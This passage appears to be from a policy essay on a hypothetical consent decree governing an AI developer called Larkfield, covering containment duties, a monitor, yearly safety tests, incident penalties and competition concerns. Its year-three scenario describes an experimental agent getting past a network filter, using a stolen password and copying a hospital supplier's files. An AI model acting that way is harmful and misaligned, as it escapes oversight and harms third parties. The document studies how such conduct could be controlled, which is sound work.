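So the chance of discovery has to exceed 25%. A 1% sample reaches that level only if the escape left traces in at least 29 sessions. For smaller incidents, the order depends on targeted searches and employees willing to speak.

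From year ten, Larkfield can apply for release if it has gone three years without a failed containment trial or an unreported serious incident. The states can object. The separate contract also withholds part of executives' bonuses for five years and cancels the withheld part after a serious breach.

### Permanent duties and yearly tests

The four duties stay the same for twenty years unless the court changes the decree itself. The tests change every year under this procedure:

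1. The monitor proposes new tests and publishes the reasons, leaving out details that would help Larkfield prepare its models for them.
2. Larkfield, the FTC, the states and outside researchers have 30 days to comment.
3. If Larkfield or any government objects, the court decides within 60 days. The old tests stay in force until then.
4. A new test takes effect 60 days after the monitor or the court settles it, and never applies to earlier conduct.

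The developer should not be able to revise its own tests. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without fully keeping that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic said it had replaced the promise in a 2024 revision and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic did not need outside approval to make it.

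Because the tests change every year, neither Larkfield nor its investors can know at signing what they will require in year eight. If the monitor raised the number of containment trials from 300 to 3,000 per model each quarter, at $100 a trial, testing 20 models would cost an extra $21.6 million a year. The draft limits any yearly increase in testing costs to 25% unless the court approves more. This gives investors some certainty, but it also lets Larkfield delay an expensive but necessary test by going to court.

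There would also be more disputes. If Larkfield challenged every revision and the court took the full 60 days each time, the two sides would spend about a sixth of the order's term arguing over tests. That would still be much better than the argument over Meta's order, which has lasted three and a half years.

The decree also has to state each duty clearly, because judges normally won't punish contempt otherwise. Larkfield could argue that a monitor who rewrites the tests is creating new duties, so the draft lets the monitor change the tests for the four duties but not add a fifth duty. If a new danger falls outside all four, the government has to file a new complaint or ask the court to modify the decree.

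### Four events in Larkfield's first eight years

The table shows how well the main terms would survive four events. The bonus contract has its own row because the Treasury and Larkfield could change it without the court.

| Term | Repayment in year two | Incident in year three | Less willing government in year five | New method in year eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment duty | Holds | Holds | Holds if a state enforces it | Holds, but its test fails |
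| Incident reports | Hold | Hold | Hold, but federal officials may ignore them | Hold |
| Protected logs and alarms | Hold | Hold | Hold if a state enforces them | Hold, but need a new test |
| Outside test before release | Holds | Holds | Holds if a state enforces it | Fails until the court approves a new trigger |
| Monitor's access | Holds | Holds, with disputes over privilege | Weakens if the government delays a new appointment | Partly fails |
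| Penalties | Hold | Hold, but may be too low | Hold if a state enforces them | Hold |
| Withheld bonuses | Hold unless the Treasury gives them up | Hold | Probably fail | Probably fail |

In year two Larkfield raises private capital and repays the $20 billion. The Treasury can no longer declare a default, but the decree does not depend on the debt. Larkfield asks the judge to end the decree, arguing that circumstances have changed. The judge refuses because the decree records that both sides expected early repayment. The monitor's fund also survives because Larkfield agreed to keep topping it up. The bonus contract is the weak point because the Treasury could agree to cancel it as part of the repayment, much as regulators in 2009 relaxed their criteria for banks that wanted to leave the rescue programme.

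In year three, one of Larkfield's experimental agents gets past a network filter, uses a stolen password and copies files from a company that supplies hospitals. Engineers notice on Monday and cut off its access to tools the same day. Managers argue about whether the incident counts as serious and don't report it until Saturday, two days late. Larkfield loses the discount for prompt reporting and owes $200 million. The agent stays offline until it passes 300 new trials.

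Larkfield's lawyers interview the engineers and claim privilege over their notes. The monitor cannot read the notes, but it has the logs and can interview the same engineers. This part of the order works well. The order does less for the hospital supplier, which receives none of the penalty and would have to sue for its losses. And if the experimental system was likely to earn Larkfield billions, a $200 million penalty may be too small to change how the company treats its next system.

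In year five a new administration considers the order a burden on an important American company. The FTC's new leaders stop acting on the monitor's reports, then join Larkfield in asking the court to end the decree. The states object, and the judge also has the monitor's public statement that Larkfield failed a containment trial eight months earlier. Larkfield cannot meet the conditions for release, so the judge has good reason to refuse. But the judge could still give in, and Congress could pass a law overriding the decree and the states' powers.

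This event exposes a mistake in the draft. The first monitor's term also ends in year five, and because the government keeps the list of candidates, an unwilling government could leave the post empty without anyone's permission. The decree should therefore keep the old monitor in place until a new one starts, and let the court draw the name if the government has not done so within 60 days. The first term could also last six years, so that it does not coincide with the first major review when it ends.

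In year eight Larkfield stops building separate models and instead runs thousands of small agents that learn from each other's work and change every day. The agents have no release date, so the fourth duty's test never begins. A containment trial on Monday may reveal little about the system on Friday. The monitor's right to use any "model" that ten employees can use is also unclear, because Larkfield says it no longer has any models.

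The permanent duties do better because they refer to AI systems and groups of agents, so Larkfield still has to contain them, report incidents and protect its logs. At the next revision, the monitor proposes daily random trials and a full outside test whenever the system's abilities rise by a set amount. But the change takes five months (30 days for comments, 60 for the court and 60 for notice), and the old tests prove very little in the meantime. The decree should let the monitor impose a temporary test at once, for up to 150 days, while Larkfield challenges it.

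A good test may not exist. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, Greenblatt admitted that researchers lacked good ways to understand and oversee many agents working together. If that were still true in year eight, the monitor could not honestly certify that Larkfield was complying. The decree would need a default rule for this situation, such as allowing Larkfield to run the new system only on a closed network until the monitor had a test that the court accepted. The expense of that restriction would give Larkfield a strong reason to help develop the test.

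### Whether the order burdens one company unfairly

Larkfield's rivals may be just as dangerous, but they could release new models without waiting for a monitor. OpenAI made a similar complaint about California's lawsuit.

One reply is that Larkfield received a benefit its rivals did not. Suppose private lenders would have charged five percentage points more than the Treasury. Larkfield would then save $1 billion a year in interest, or $2 billion if it repaid after two years. Suppose also that the monitor delays one major release a year by two weeks, at a cost of $192 million each time. The delays and the monitor's fees, which fall to $10.8 million a year after the third year, would use up the $2 billion in savings in the order's tenth year. If the monitor halved the delay by testing earlier, the savings would last until about year nineteen. These figures leave out the largest benefit, which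 is that the loan kept Larkfield from failing.

This gives the government a reason to keep the tests quick and to let Larkfield apply for release in year ten. The government could also reduce the difference between Larkfield and its rivals. Some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for all developers of the most powerful models, according to Reuters. If that became law, the decree could accept the national audit in place of any Larkfield test that was no stricter.

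Part of the objection remains. If customers left Larkfield for a less careful rival, the order could make the public less safe. Only rules for the whole industry could prevent that, because the decree binds only Larkfield.

### Whether the order protects an approved incumbent

The order could also help Larkfield too much. Customers might treat a company with a government-approved monitor as safe, and officials might prefer to buy from it. A new rival could struggle to pay for similar tests.

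In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, raised a related concern, saying he would be "deeply suspicious" if AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. According to NDTV Profit, he thought they wanted barriers against competitors and said, "That sure sounds like moat digging." The companies that signed the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If Larkfield joined those meetings, it could promote tests that suited its own technology.

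The decree can limit this advantage. It should prohibit Larkfield from advertising the monitor's reports as approval and state that a good report is no defence if the company causes harm. The second rule could conflict with California's approach, under which an audit can help reduce liability, so the states that sign the decree would have to agree that this approach does not apply to Larkfield's monitor. The decree should also give Larkfield no exemption from antitrust law.

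Smaller developers would benefit if they could use the monitor's tests instead of paying to develop their own. But if the monitor published its current tests, Larkfield could train its models to pass them. The monitor could instead publish each set after replacing it. The tests would be a year old by then but still useful to smaller developers.
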